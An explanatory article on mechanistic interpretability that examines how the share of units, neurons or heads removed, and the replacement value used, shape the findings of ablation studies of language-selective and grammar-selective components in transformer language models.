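# How the share of components removed changes what ablation studies of transformers find

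## What is an ablated fraction, and what is it supposed to show?

In an ablation study, researchers switch off part of a system and measure what the system can no longer do. Physicians long ago used the same idea to infer the function of a brain region from the abilities patients lost when it was injured. The experiment is much easier with an artificial neural network, because a researcher can disable any set of internal parts exactly, run the network again, and restore the parts afterwards. Ablation is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the field that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

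Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. In a typical ablation study, researchers choose a behaviour, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and test whether a small set of the model's components is responsible for it. They rank all components by apparent relevance to the behaviour, remove the top-ranked ones, and compare the damage with that from removing the same number at random. The ablated fraction is the number of components removed divided by the total number of that kind in the model. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know this fraction, which kind of component the researchers counted, and what they replaced the removed components with.

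### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Inside a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learns in training, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. The second is a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. It computes a long list of intermediate values, each called an MLP neuron, and combines them into an output.

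Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. The equation in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the sum explicit. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then

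h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added,

where h(0) is the starting vector. A last step turns the final vector into probabilities.

In much of the evidence on ablation, a unit is one coordinate of this vector at the output of one layer. Coordinate 17 after layer 5 and coordinate 17 after layer 6 count as two units. A unit holds one entry of a running total and computes nothing itself, whereas an MLP neuron computes a contribution to that total. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives this contribution as the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed row of weights. One neuron therefore changes all the coordinates at once, in fixed proportions. An attention head also adds a whole vector, which is its output multiplied by its own weight matrix.

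These kinds of component differ enormously in number. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on Meta's open-weight model family, has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a vector of 4,096 coordinates, 14,336 MLP neurons per layer and 32 heads per layer. The same percentage then buys very different amounts of damage (counts rounded down):

| Component | Total in the model | 0.125% | 1% | 5% |
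|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | 163 | 1,310 | 6,553 |
| MLP neurons | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | 573 | 4,587 | 22,937 |
| Attention heads | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 51 |
| Layers | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single head is 0.098% of the heads and a single layer is 3.1% of the layers, so these are the smallest fractions that can be ablated when whole heads or layers are removed.

Some studies use other denominators. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports ablating the "top 1%" of parameters, the individual weights, chosen separately within each layer and type of component. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 1% of all parameters would be about 80 million weights. The ablation raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by several orders of magnitude. This result is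 not directly comparable to the effect of removing 1% of units or 1% of heads, because the percentages count different things. Loose vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. For example, a news item from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, describes a study of units under a heading about fewer than 100 "neurons".

Even a count of units can be slightly misleading, because it can include the same coordinate at several layers. The 1,310 units that make up 1% of the Llama model might be 1,310 different coordinates, each at one layer, or as few as 41 coordinates, nearly all of them at every layer. What a layer adds to the residual stream tends to stay there, so a coordinate that stands out after one layer may well stand out after the next.

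### Ways of switching a component off

Later layers use a component's output, so a researcher who removes the component has to supply a replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, describes the usual choices. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zero. Mean ablation uses its average activation over many inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a contrasting input, which the researcher writes to match the original except in the information under study. For example, if the model should complete "Mary and John went shopping, and Mary handed an apple to" with "John", the contrasting input has the same wording with different names. Counterfactual ablation gives the cleanest comparison when such pairs exist, but somebody has to construct them for every new task,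 which may be impossible for a broad ability.

The choice of replacement matters because an ablation can do two kinds of harm. Li and Janson call them deletion, the loss of information the component carried, and spoofing, the harm from the replacement itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or push them into states that training never produced. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the replacement constant that harms the model least. On the names task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP block, this constant caused 11% as much loss as zero and 33% as much as the mean. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement. This is one task in one small model, with one component removed at a time, but it is reason enough to check which replacement was used when reading any damage figure.

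Zeroing a unit also differs from zeroing an MLP neuron. The residual stream after layer 30 of the Llama model can be laid out as a table with 431,041 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row is one contribution: the embedding, or what one head or MLP neuron in the 30 layers has added. Each column is a coordinate, and the column sums form the vector that layer 31 receives. Zeroing one MLP neuron removes one row, which changes nothing if the neuron's activation was already zero on this input. Zeroing one unit removes a whole column, which includes a piece of the embedding and of every contribution so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless another layer actively deletes it, so a late unit contains contributions from many layers. Zeroing the unit removes them all, though layers 31 and 32 can still write to the coordinate afterwards.

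Heads and MLPs read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so one could in principle rotate the stream's coordinate axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. By this argument, the architecture doesn't guarantee that a single coordinate is meaningful, and a behaviour may depend on a direction that combines hundreds of coordinates.

### From two sets of sentences to a list of units

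The ranking comes from a procedure called a localiser. A widely used version, in *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024), comes from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by scanning the person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words, and looking for the places that respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same material: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, cut to equal length in tokens.

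For each of the 480 items they recorded every unit's activation at the final token. In the Llama model this gives 131,072 units with 240 values for sentences and 240 for non-words. They then ran a Welch t-test on each unit, a standard test for a difference between two averages that does not assume equal spread in the two groups:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/240 + v_N/240).

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's mean activation magnitudes for sentences and non-words, and v_S and v_N are the variances. A unit with a large positive t responds reliably more strongly to sentences than to non-words. The researchers ranked all units in the model by t, regardless of layer, and removed the top k percent, for k = 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They then tested the model on separate benchmarks. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the remainder and averaged the results over three draws.

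The t value depends as much on the consistency of a unit's response as on the size of the difference. A unit whose averages differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, has a t of about 11. A unit whose averages differ by 1.0, with a standard deviation of 2, has a t of about 5.5 and ranks lower, though its difference is ten times as large. The recipe also returns a set of units whether or not the model contains a specialised group, because every ranking has a top 1%, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) adapted the localiser to single grammatical rules in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They list the fixed percentage among their limitations because it can miss a representation that spreads over more of the model.

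Their study also shows how to separate selection from testing when both use the same kind of material. For each rule, they ranked units on 500 of 1,000 sentence pairs, set the top 1% of units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs. Without that split, a set of units could look important only because it fitted peculiarities of the sentences used to select it.

### Measuring the damage

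The sentence pairs come from BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, generated from templates that linguists wrote. The sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is acceptable, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", or "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The model scores a point if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Individual human raters agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of raters agreed 96.4% of the time.

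A model with no grammatical knowledge left would be right on about half the pairs, so 50% serves as the floor. An intact model that scores 82% can lose about 32 points before further damage stops lowering its score. A model that consistently prefers the wrong sentence can score below 50%. A simple model based on five-word sequences, which Warstadt and colleagues included for comparison, scored 36.9% on the sentences testing ellipsis. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%.

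With an accuracy score in hand, the comparison takes a simple form. Let A(0) be the accuracy of the intact model, A_T(f) its accuracy after targeted ablation of a fraction f, and A_R(f) its average accuracy after random ablations of the same size. Then

D_T(f) = A(0) − A_T(f) is the targeted drop,

D_R(f) = A(0) − A_R(f) is the random drop,

and researchers can compare the two by their gap, D_T(f) − D_R(f), in percentage points, or by their ratio, D_T(f) / D_R(f).

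The gap and the ratio can give very different impressions. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, AlKhamissi and colleagues measured a BLiMP score of 81.90% intact, 79.60% without the top 0.125% of units, and 81.89% without the same number of random units. The ratio of the two drops is 230, while the gap between them is 2.3 points. When random ablation does almost nothing, the ratio's denominator is mostly noise, and the ratio turns negative if a random draw happens to raise accuracy. The gap is the safer summary, though the floor limits it.

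Both measures depend on the value that replaces the removed activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their 1% ablation twice, once with zeros and once with mean values. With zeros, accuracy averaged over seven models fell by 7.61 points for the targeted units and 1.68 for random ones, a gap of 5.93. With mean values, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82, a gap of 2.06. The gap shrank because the drop for random units more than tripled. In five of the seven models, the two methods gave almost the same pattern of drops across grammatical rules, and those models have average activations close to zero. The agreement was weakest in GPT-2 XL, where the averages are often far from zero.

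By definition, the gap is zero at both f = 0 and f = 1. At f = 0 no components have been removed, so both drops are zero. At f = 1 the targeted set and the random set are both the entire model, so the drops are equal. (This assumes that the control may draw on all components. If it excludes the targeted ones, as in AlKhamissi and colleagues' design, it can match the targeted set in size only up to f = 1/2.) A gap that opens at a small fraction must therefore close again at a larger one. If a study reports only one fraction, readers cannot tell whether the gap was still growing or already shrinking at that point.

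### What a large gap does not prove

If D_T is large and D_R is small, the number of missing components alone cannot explain the damage, at least at the fraction tested. Researchers usually also conclude that the selected set must carry the behaviour, but the experiment does not establish this.

The experiment supports a form of necessity, in that the model does much worse without these components when everything else is in place. It does not show that the components are sufficient to produce the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off, or that they serve this behaviour in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of specificity in their own results, where a model that has lost its language units can no longer understand its input and so fails every task given in words. To establish specificity, a study also has to measure other behaviours that the model could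 still perform if the damage were selective.

The random control is also weaker than it looks, because random components differ from selected ones in more than relevance; they may have smaller activations, for example. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) added a stricter comparison. The study applied localisers for mathematical reasoning and for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, then zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%. Zeroing the top units did not lower scores significantly more than zeroing the controls. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the lowest-ranked units lowered scores the most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the units from the mathematics localiser lowered scores more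 than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind localiser. If the study had reported only how the mathematics units affected theory-of-mind scores, it might have seemed to show that those units are specifically important for theory of mind.

Some of this may be due to limited material, since the theory-of-mind localiser uses only 20 short stories to rank hundreds of thousands of units. But even with richer material, the results depend on how relevance is scored. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an audit of 17 models that looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English. It scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by its gradient, an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the model's error. Removing the Chinese set hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English set hurt English more than Chinese in only 5, so only those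 5 showed what neuroscientists call a double dissociation. A different measure of importance changed which language showed the selective effect and how cleanly the two languages separated. The audit still supported the narrower claim that most models contain some language-specific structure that a localiser can find.

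## How far does accuracy fall when up to one percent of units is removed?

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the localiser that contrasts sentences with non-words to measure how the performance of ten models changes as more units are ablated. They released the experiment as a preprint in 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their appendix gives every model's score on every benchmark at each of the four ablated fractions, from 0.125% to 1%. All ten models have open weights and at most 13 billion parameters.

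They tested each model on BLiMP and two other benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 subtasks that test syntactic knowledge, and GLUE has 8 that test broader understanding, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. On all three, the model's answer is the candidate to which it assigns the highest probability. The GLUE prompts include two worked examples, which the intact models needed to reach reasonable scores.

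### The average curve

The paper plots the average change over the ten models but prints only their individual scores. The drops below, in percentage points, are averages calculated from those scores.

| Ablated fraction | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE | Mean of the three | Random control, mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 18.0 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.25% | 26.9 | 15.0 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 0.4 |
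| 0.5% | 40.3 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 25.5 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 46.4 | 23.9 | 15.2 | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Removing 1% of units lowers accuracy a little over twice as much as removing an eighth as many. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of units removed, it would be nearly 99 points at 1%, more than the 73 points the intact models averaged. Removing the units ranked between 0.5% and 1% adds just 3 points to the drop.

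Removing randomly chosen units does far less harm throughout. AlKhamissi and colleagues report an effect of 0.8 standard deviations for the smallest targeted ablation, which is large by the usual convention, and 0.1 for the matching random ablation. This comparison is fairly demanding because some of the randomly chosen units may also respond more to sentences than to non-words.

Accuracy falls by different amounts on the three benchmarks. The average SyntaxGym score drops by more than half, from 80.8% to 34.4%. The average GLUE score falls much less, and it recovers slightly between 0.5% and 1% removal. The fall is smaller partly because several models already scored low on GLUE when intact. Intact GPT-2 Large, for example, scores 45.4%, below the 46.3% that Phi-3.5 Mini scores after losing 1% of its units. The mean of the three benchmarks therefore understates how much the weaker models'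 grammar deteriorates.

Within GLUE, scores fell much further on the tests of grammatical acceptability and sentiment than on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests may rely on other units. But scores would also fall less on a test where the intact model was close to guessing.

### Different models, different curves

The smooth average does not describe most of the models. The next table gives each model's mean score over the three benchmarks, in percent.

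| Model | Units in 1% | Intact | 0.125% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 460 | 69.2 | 61.0 | 55.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 768 | 71.0 | 68.9 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 368 | 69.7 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 860 | 74.8 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 43.5 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 983 | 77.7 | 54.9 | 46.7 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
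| Llama 2 7B | 1,310 | 72.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 59.8 | 34.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,310 | 77.1 | 75.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,310 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 1,454 | 69.6 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 51.9 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Differences in model size cannot explain all of the variation in accuracy loss. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of units, so 0.125% is 163 units in each. Removing that many lowers accuracy by 20.8 points in Llama 2, 11.7 in Mistral and only 1.6 in Llama 3.1. At 1%, the losses are much closer together, at 32.0, 30.9 and 21.2 points.

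GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B have three quite different curves. Because each fraction is double the one before, the later steps add many more units than the earlier ones, and it helps to divide the extra loss by the number of units added. The result, per 100 added units, is:

| Step | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125% | 14.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.125% to 0.25% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
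| 0.25% to 0.5% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1.1 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

GPT-2 Large's accuracy falls fastest at the start. Removing the first 57 units lowers it by 8.2 points, or 0.14 points per unit, while removing the last 230 lowers it by 2.6 points, or 0.01 per unit, about a thirteenth as much. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed these lower-ranked units only from a model that had already lost the top 230, so the small drop does not show that they are unimportant in themselves. Measuring their contribution to an otherwise intact model would require a separate ablation of ranks 231 to 460.

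Llama 3.1 8B comes closer than the other two models to losing accuracy in proportion to the number of units removed. Removing the first 0.5% of units lowers its accuracy by 8.2 points, and removing the next 0.5% lowers it by another 13.0, so the loss per unit stays between 0.01 and 0.02 points. The loss speeds up more clearly on SyntaxGym, where removing the first 655 units lowers accuracy by 6.9 points and removing the next 655 lowers it by 19.0.

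In Llama 2 13B, each additional unit removed does more harm than the last until the model collapses. Its score falls by 25 points as the share removed rises from 0.25% to 0.5%, which is well over half of its total loss, and then rises by 2 points. With 0.5% removed, its BLiMP score is 51.2%, about what guessing would give, and its SyntaxGym score is down to 23.9%.

After losing 1% of their units, six of the ten models, including Llama 2 13B, score between 49% and 56% on BLiMP and below 30% on SyntaxGym. Their mean scores over the three benchmarks are between 37% and 42%. A model in that range has little measurable language ability left, so the benchmarks cannot be used to rank such models by how badly damaged they are.

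Small differences near the floor also mean little. Three models score higher with 1% of their units removed than with 0.5% removed, although the larger set contains the smaller one. Phi-3.5 Mini rises the most, by 3.5 points, mainly because its GLUE score recovers from 33.4% to 46.3%. The extra ablation probably didn't repair anything. A broken model still scores one candidate answer highest, and changing its activations further can increase the number of correct answers as easily as reduce it.

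GPT-2 Large flattens for some other reason, at least in part, because its BLiMP score at 1% is still 66.1%.

### Accuracy and fluent text

A model can keep some accuracy after it loses the ability to write coherent text. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave five of the models the words "The quick brown fox" to continue. All five intact models added "jumps over the lazy dog". Without the top 1% of units, Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool", and Llama 3.1 8B produced a loop of fragments such as "of" and "An". Mistral still chose the grammatical sentence in 61.9% of BLiMP pairs, and Llama did so in 67.2%.

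A model gets a BLiMP item right if it even slightly prefers the better sentence, including when it would never produce either one. To write text, the model has to rank a sensible next token above every other token in its vocabulary, many times in a row. The accuracy curves may therefore understate the damage a user would notice. One prompt is only an illustration, though, and the paper gives no continuations for the smaller fractions.

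### How many units is that?

Because the models differ in size, the same percentage can be very different numbers of units. In EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025), the lead author, Badr AlKhamissi, says that probably fewer than 100 neurons, "about 1% of units", are extremely relevant to language, and that a model fails completely without them. The paper's own counts contradict the figure of fewer than 100, since one percent is between 368 and 2,048 units in the ten models.

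The removed set has fewer than 100 units only in the three smallest models. Removing 46 units from Gemma 2B lowers accuracy by 24.3 points and takes its BLiMP score from 81.1% to 56.3%, which is close to complete failure. Removing 57 units from GPT-2 Large lowers accuracy by 8.2 points, and removing 96 from GPT-2 XL lowers it by 2.1. Phi-3.5 Mini and Gemma 7B lose more than 20 points with only slightly larger sets, of 122 and 107 units. Llama 2 13B collapses only when somewhere between 512 and 1,024 units are removed. "Fewer than 100" is therefore a fair description of only one or two of these models.

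### The random control

Removing a random 1% of units lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 2.9 points in nine of the ten models. The exception is Gemma 2B, which scores 68.9% with 0.5% of units removed at random and 60.3% with 1% removed, so doubling the fraction increases the drop from 0.8 points to 9.5. Its SyntaxGym score falls the most, from 79.5% to 65.9%. Gemma 2B is also the only one of the five models given the fox sentence whose continuation changed after random ablation. In the new continuation, the fox jumped over a lamb.

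The published score is an average over three draws. Every draw may have caused a moderate loss, which would mean that Gemma 2B is generally fragile at 1% removal. Alternatively, the score may have fallen to about 43% in one draw and stayed near 69% in the other two, which would mean that one random set did as much harm as removing the top 0.25% and the other two did almost none.

Averaged over the ten models, the gap between targeted and random removal grows from 24.7 points at 0.5% to 26.1 at 1%. But it shrinks in five of the models, where it seems to have peaked before 1%. In Gemma 2B it falls from 30.3 to 22.0 points, entirely because of the random control. In Gemma 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and the two Llama 2 models it shrinks by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

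### Does the pattern hold in a newer model?

AlKhamissi and colleagues list the small size of their models among their study's limitations. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and varied the ablated fraction in one of them, Qwen2.5 32B. They removed MLP neurons instead of units and used a different localiser. For each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, they estimated how strongly each neuron influences the choice between two answers. They then removed the top-ranked neurons and tested the model on other tasks from the same domain. For example, they might remove neurons selected on addition problems and test the model on logic.

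Accuracy on the targeted tasks fell by 15.0 points when 0.05% of neurons were removed, by 18.3 points at 0.1% and by 29.0 points at 1%. Removing twenty times as many neurons only about doubled the drop, so the decline levels off even more than in the ten-model average for units. On tasks from other domains, which served as the control, accuracy fell by 1.2, 2.0 and 6.2 points, about a fivefold increase over the same range.

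The sizes of these drops cannot be compared with those for units, because Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation and AlKhamissi and colleagues used zeros. Counterfactual ablation deletes information and also feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues removed the top 0.1% of neurons for language tasks, accuracy on other language tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that zeroing can do the kind of harm that Li and Janson call spoofing. This is a greater worry if some of the units are outlier dimensions, whose activations are many times larger than others in their layer. Still, both experiments find that damage grows much more slowly than the ablated fraction, which is reassuring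 because they used different components, localisers and replacement values.

A test without any ablation also suggests that the highest-ranked units are the most distinctive. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the activations of selected units to predict brain activity in people reading sentences. When very few units were selected, language-selective ones predicted it better than random ones. In permutation tests, this advantage was significant up to 0.0625% of units in one set of brain recordings and up to 0.25% in the other. At 0.5% and 1%, the difference was not significant in either set. A large enough random sample may predict the recordings as well as the language-selective units do, so the lower-ranked units need not be useless.

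### What a single fraction would have shown

The results for the four fractions support a fairly strong claim about language. In all ten models, removing the top 1% of units does far more harm than removing a random 1%, and in most of them removing a much smaller set already does serious harm. The claim does not extend to other abilities, because the same researchers found units for mathematics and theory of mind in only some models. Testing only one of the fractions would have led to different conclusions about several models.

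When 0.125% of units are removed, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and Llama 2 7B each lose more than 20 points of accuracy, while GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B lose about 2. On SyntaxGym, Llama 3.1's score rises by 0.2 points. But when the cut-off is lowered to include more units, the same localiser finds a set whose removal lowers Llama 3.1's accuracy by 21 points. The 0.125% result alone would suggest that Llama 3.1 has no small set of units on which its language depends, or that the localiser fails to find one.

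With 0.25% of units removed, Llama 2 13B loses 16.0 points, close to the ten-model average of 17.5, and still scores 74.8% on BLiMP. At 0.5% it loses 41.0 points, the most of any model and five times the loss of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who tested only 0.5% might have looked for the cause of this fragility in the model's training or design, without knowing that at 0.25% it had lost less than Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B or Phi-3.5 Mini.

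Removing the selected 1% of units lowers accuracy by at least 13 points in all ten models, so a study that tested only that share would correctly report a large effect in each. It would not show how concentrated the effect is. The first eighth of those units accounts for 77% of the loss in Gemma 2B and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B. The study would also record that removing 1% of units at random lowers Gemma 2B's accuracy by 9.5 points, but not that removing half as many lowers it by less than one point.

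## What changes between one and five percent?

Targeted and random ablation do equal damage when every component is removed, so if the gap between them is still growing at 1%, it must close at some larger fraction. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated grammar units at 0.5%, 1% and 5%. By 5%, the gap had shrunk by more than half.

Their localiser is narrower than the one that contrasts sentences with non-words. It compares each unit's responses to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of BLiMP, separately for each of the benchmark's 67 phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Each of the seven models therefore has 67 sets of "top 1%" units. The researchers tested each set on sentence pairs not used to select it and averaged the random control over four draws. The table gives their average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, with the gap and ratio calculated from those drops.

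| Ablated fraction | Targeted drop | Random drop | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

The largest ablation does the most damage but gives the weakest evidence that the selected units are special. Targeted ablation causes a drop of 15.17 points at 5%, about twice the 7.61-point drop at 1%. However, the drop from random ablation is 84% as large as the targeted one at 5%, compared with only 22% at 1%.

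Going from 1% to 5% removes five times as many units, but it doubles the targeted drop in accuracy and multiplies the random drop by 7.6. Accuracy falls by a further 7.6 points if the researchers continue down the ranking and by a further 11.0 if they pick units at random. The researchers removed the units ranked between 1% and 5% from models that had already lost accuracy, and on some phenomena those models may have been close to the 50% floor, so the smaller targeted step doesn't show that these units matter less than average ones. A floor can't explain why the random drop grows faster than the share removed. The most likely explanation is that a larger random draw has a better chance of including one of a few very influential units. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which used a different kind of component and harder benchmarks, found that Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on all four tests only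 when the random share approached 10% of neurons.

Three fractions are too few to show where the gap peaks. The gap is larger at 1% than at 0.5% or 5%, but it could be even larger at 2% or 3%.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues present the results at 0.5% and 5% as replications because targeted ablation causes a larger drop than random ablation each time. The direction of the effect does replicate, but its size changes a great deal. Their other main result, that different kinds of agreement share many units, holds at all three fractions. The evidence about which units respond to which rule therefore still holds at 5%, but the evidence that the models depend on those units is much weaker.

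These two kinds of evidence also support different conclusions at 1%. When the researchers selected units twice, on separate halves of the sentence pairs, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% expected for random sets. The phenomena with the most repeatable sets did not show significantly larger drops after ablation. A localiser can therefore select the same units repeatedly even if the model's answer does not depend on them.

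A study of medical knowledge illustrates why a drop at 5% needs its own control. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the top 1% of neurons lowered performance by 20%, zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%, and zeroing all of them lowered it by 93%. These are relative decreases, so they can't be compared directly with the points in the table. Zeroing the top 5% caused about two thirds of the damage of zeroing them all. That could mean that medical knowledge sits in a small set of neurons, or that the model was breaking down generally. The selection rule strengthens the case for general breakdown because it ranked neurons by average activation, not by a contrast between medical and other text. A neuron that is highly active on all text would therefore rank near the top.

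### Seven models behind one average

The average drop of 7.61 points at 1% conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Units in 1% | Targeted drop at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 768 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 860 | 3.92 |
| Falcon3 3B | 675 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 983 | 5.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 870 | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1,228 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,310 | 12.72 |

Gemma and Mistral account for 63% of the total drop, and the other five models average 3.9 points. Mistral's drop of 12.72 points matches the average random drop at 5% only by coincidence. DeepSeek's drop is smaller than the 1.68 points that random removal causes on average across the seven models, and its scores rise on some phenomena and fall on others. Size does not explain the difference between DeepSeek and Mistral, because they have nearly the same number of parameters and units. The 1% ablation gives no good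 reason to believe that the localiser found units DeepSeek needs.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B, which allows a rough comparison of localisers. Removing the 1% of units that respond most to sentences over non-words lowered BLiMP accuracy by 8.5 points in GPT-2 XL and 21.6 in Mistral. Removing the 1% that respond most to the rule under test lowered it by 4.1 and 12.7. The two teams scored the sentences with different software, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of about two in both models. Removing the units found by the broader localiser therefore harms grammar more than removing the units selected for grammar. One explanation is that the two sentences in a BLiMP pair are almost identical, so a unit that supports language processing in general responds equally to both and gets a low rank. The narrower localiser misses such units, which reduces the drop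 but may make the selected set more specific.

The results also depend on the value that replaces the removed activations. With mean values instead of zeros, removing random units did much more harm, and the gap at 1% was 2.06 points, smaller than the 2.45 points found with zeros at 5%. Switching from zeros to means at 1% therefore weakened the evidence about as much as increasing the share of units removed from 1% to 5%.

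This weakening probably comes from only two of the seven models. Mean ablation usually sets each unit to its own average, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single mean for each phenomenon, computed over all units in all layers. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, this mean was about a ten-thousandth or less, which is practically zero, so the drop from ablating random units should hardly have changed. But the average drop across the seven models rose by 4.14 points, or 29 points in total, so GPT-2 XL and Gemma must account for nearly all of the increase, an average of about 14 or 15 points each. If that is right, the mean was a harmful value to put into random units in those two models, and the result is weak evidence about the other five.

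### When the control is another ability

A random control cannot show whether the selected components serve one behaviour or many. For a stricter comparison, Han and colleagues removed the neurons that matter for each of 46 tasks in turn and tested the model on the other 45. Of the 2,070 combinations, 580 pair tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, and 1,490 pair tasks from different domains.

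Across the six models, ablating the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for a task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. The top 0.1% is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. In every model, the within-domain drop was 6 to 12 times the cross-domain drop.

The average within-domain drop of 25.9 points is high largely because of formal reasoning, which contains 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Its average drop is 32.0 points, compared with 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the overall average to 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant.

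The supplement extends the experiment to 5% in one model, Qwen2.5 32B, and averages the four domains equally. The last column is the ratio of extra within-domain damage to extra cross-domain damage at each step.

| Ablated fraction | Neurons | Within domain | Across domains | Gap | Ratio | Ratio of added damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 884 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
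| 1% | 17,694 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 88,473 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

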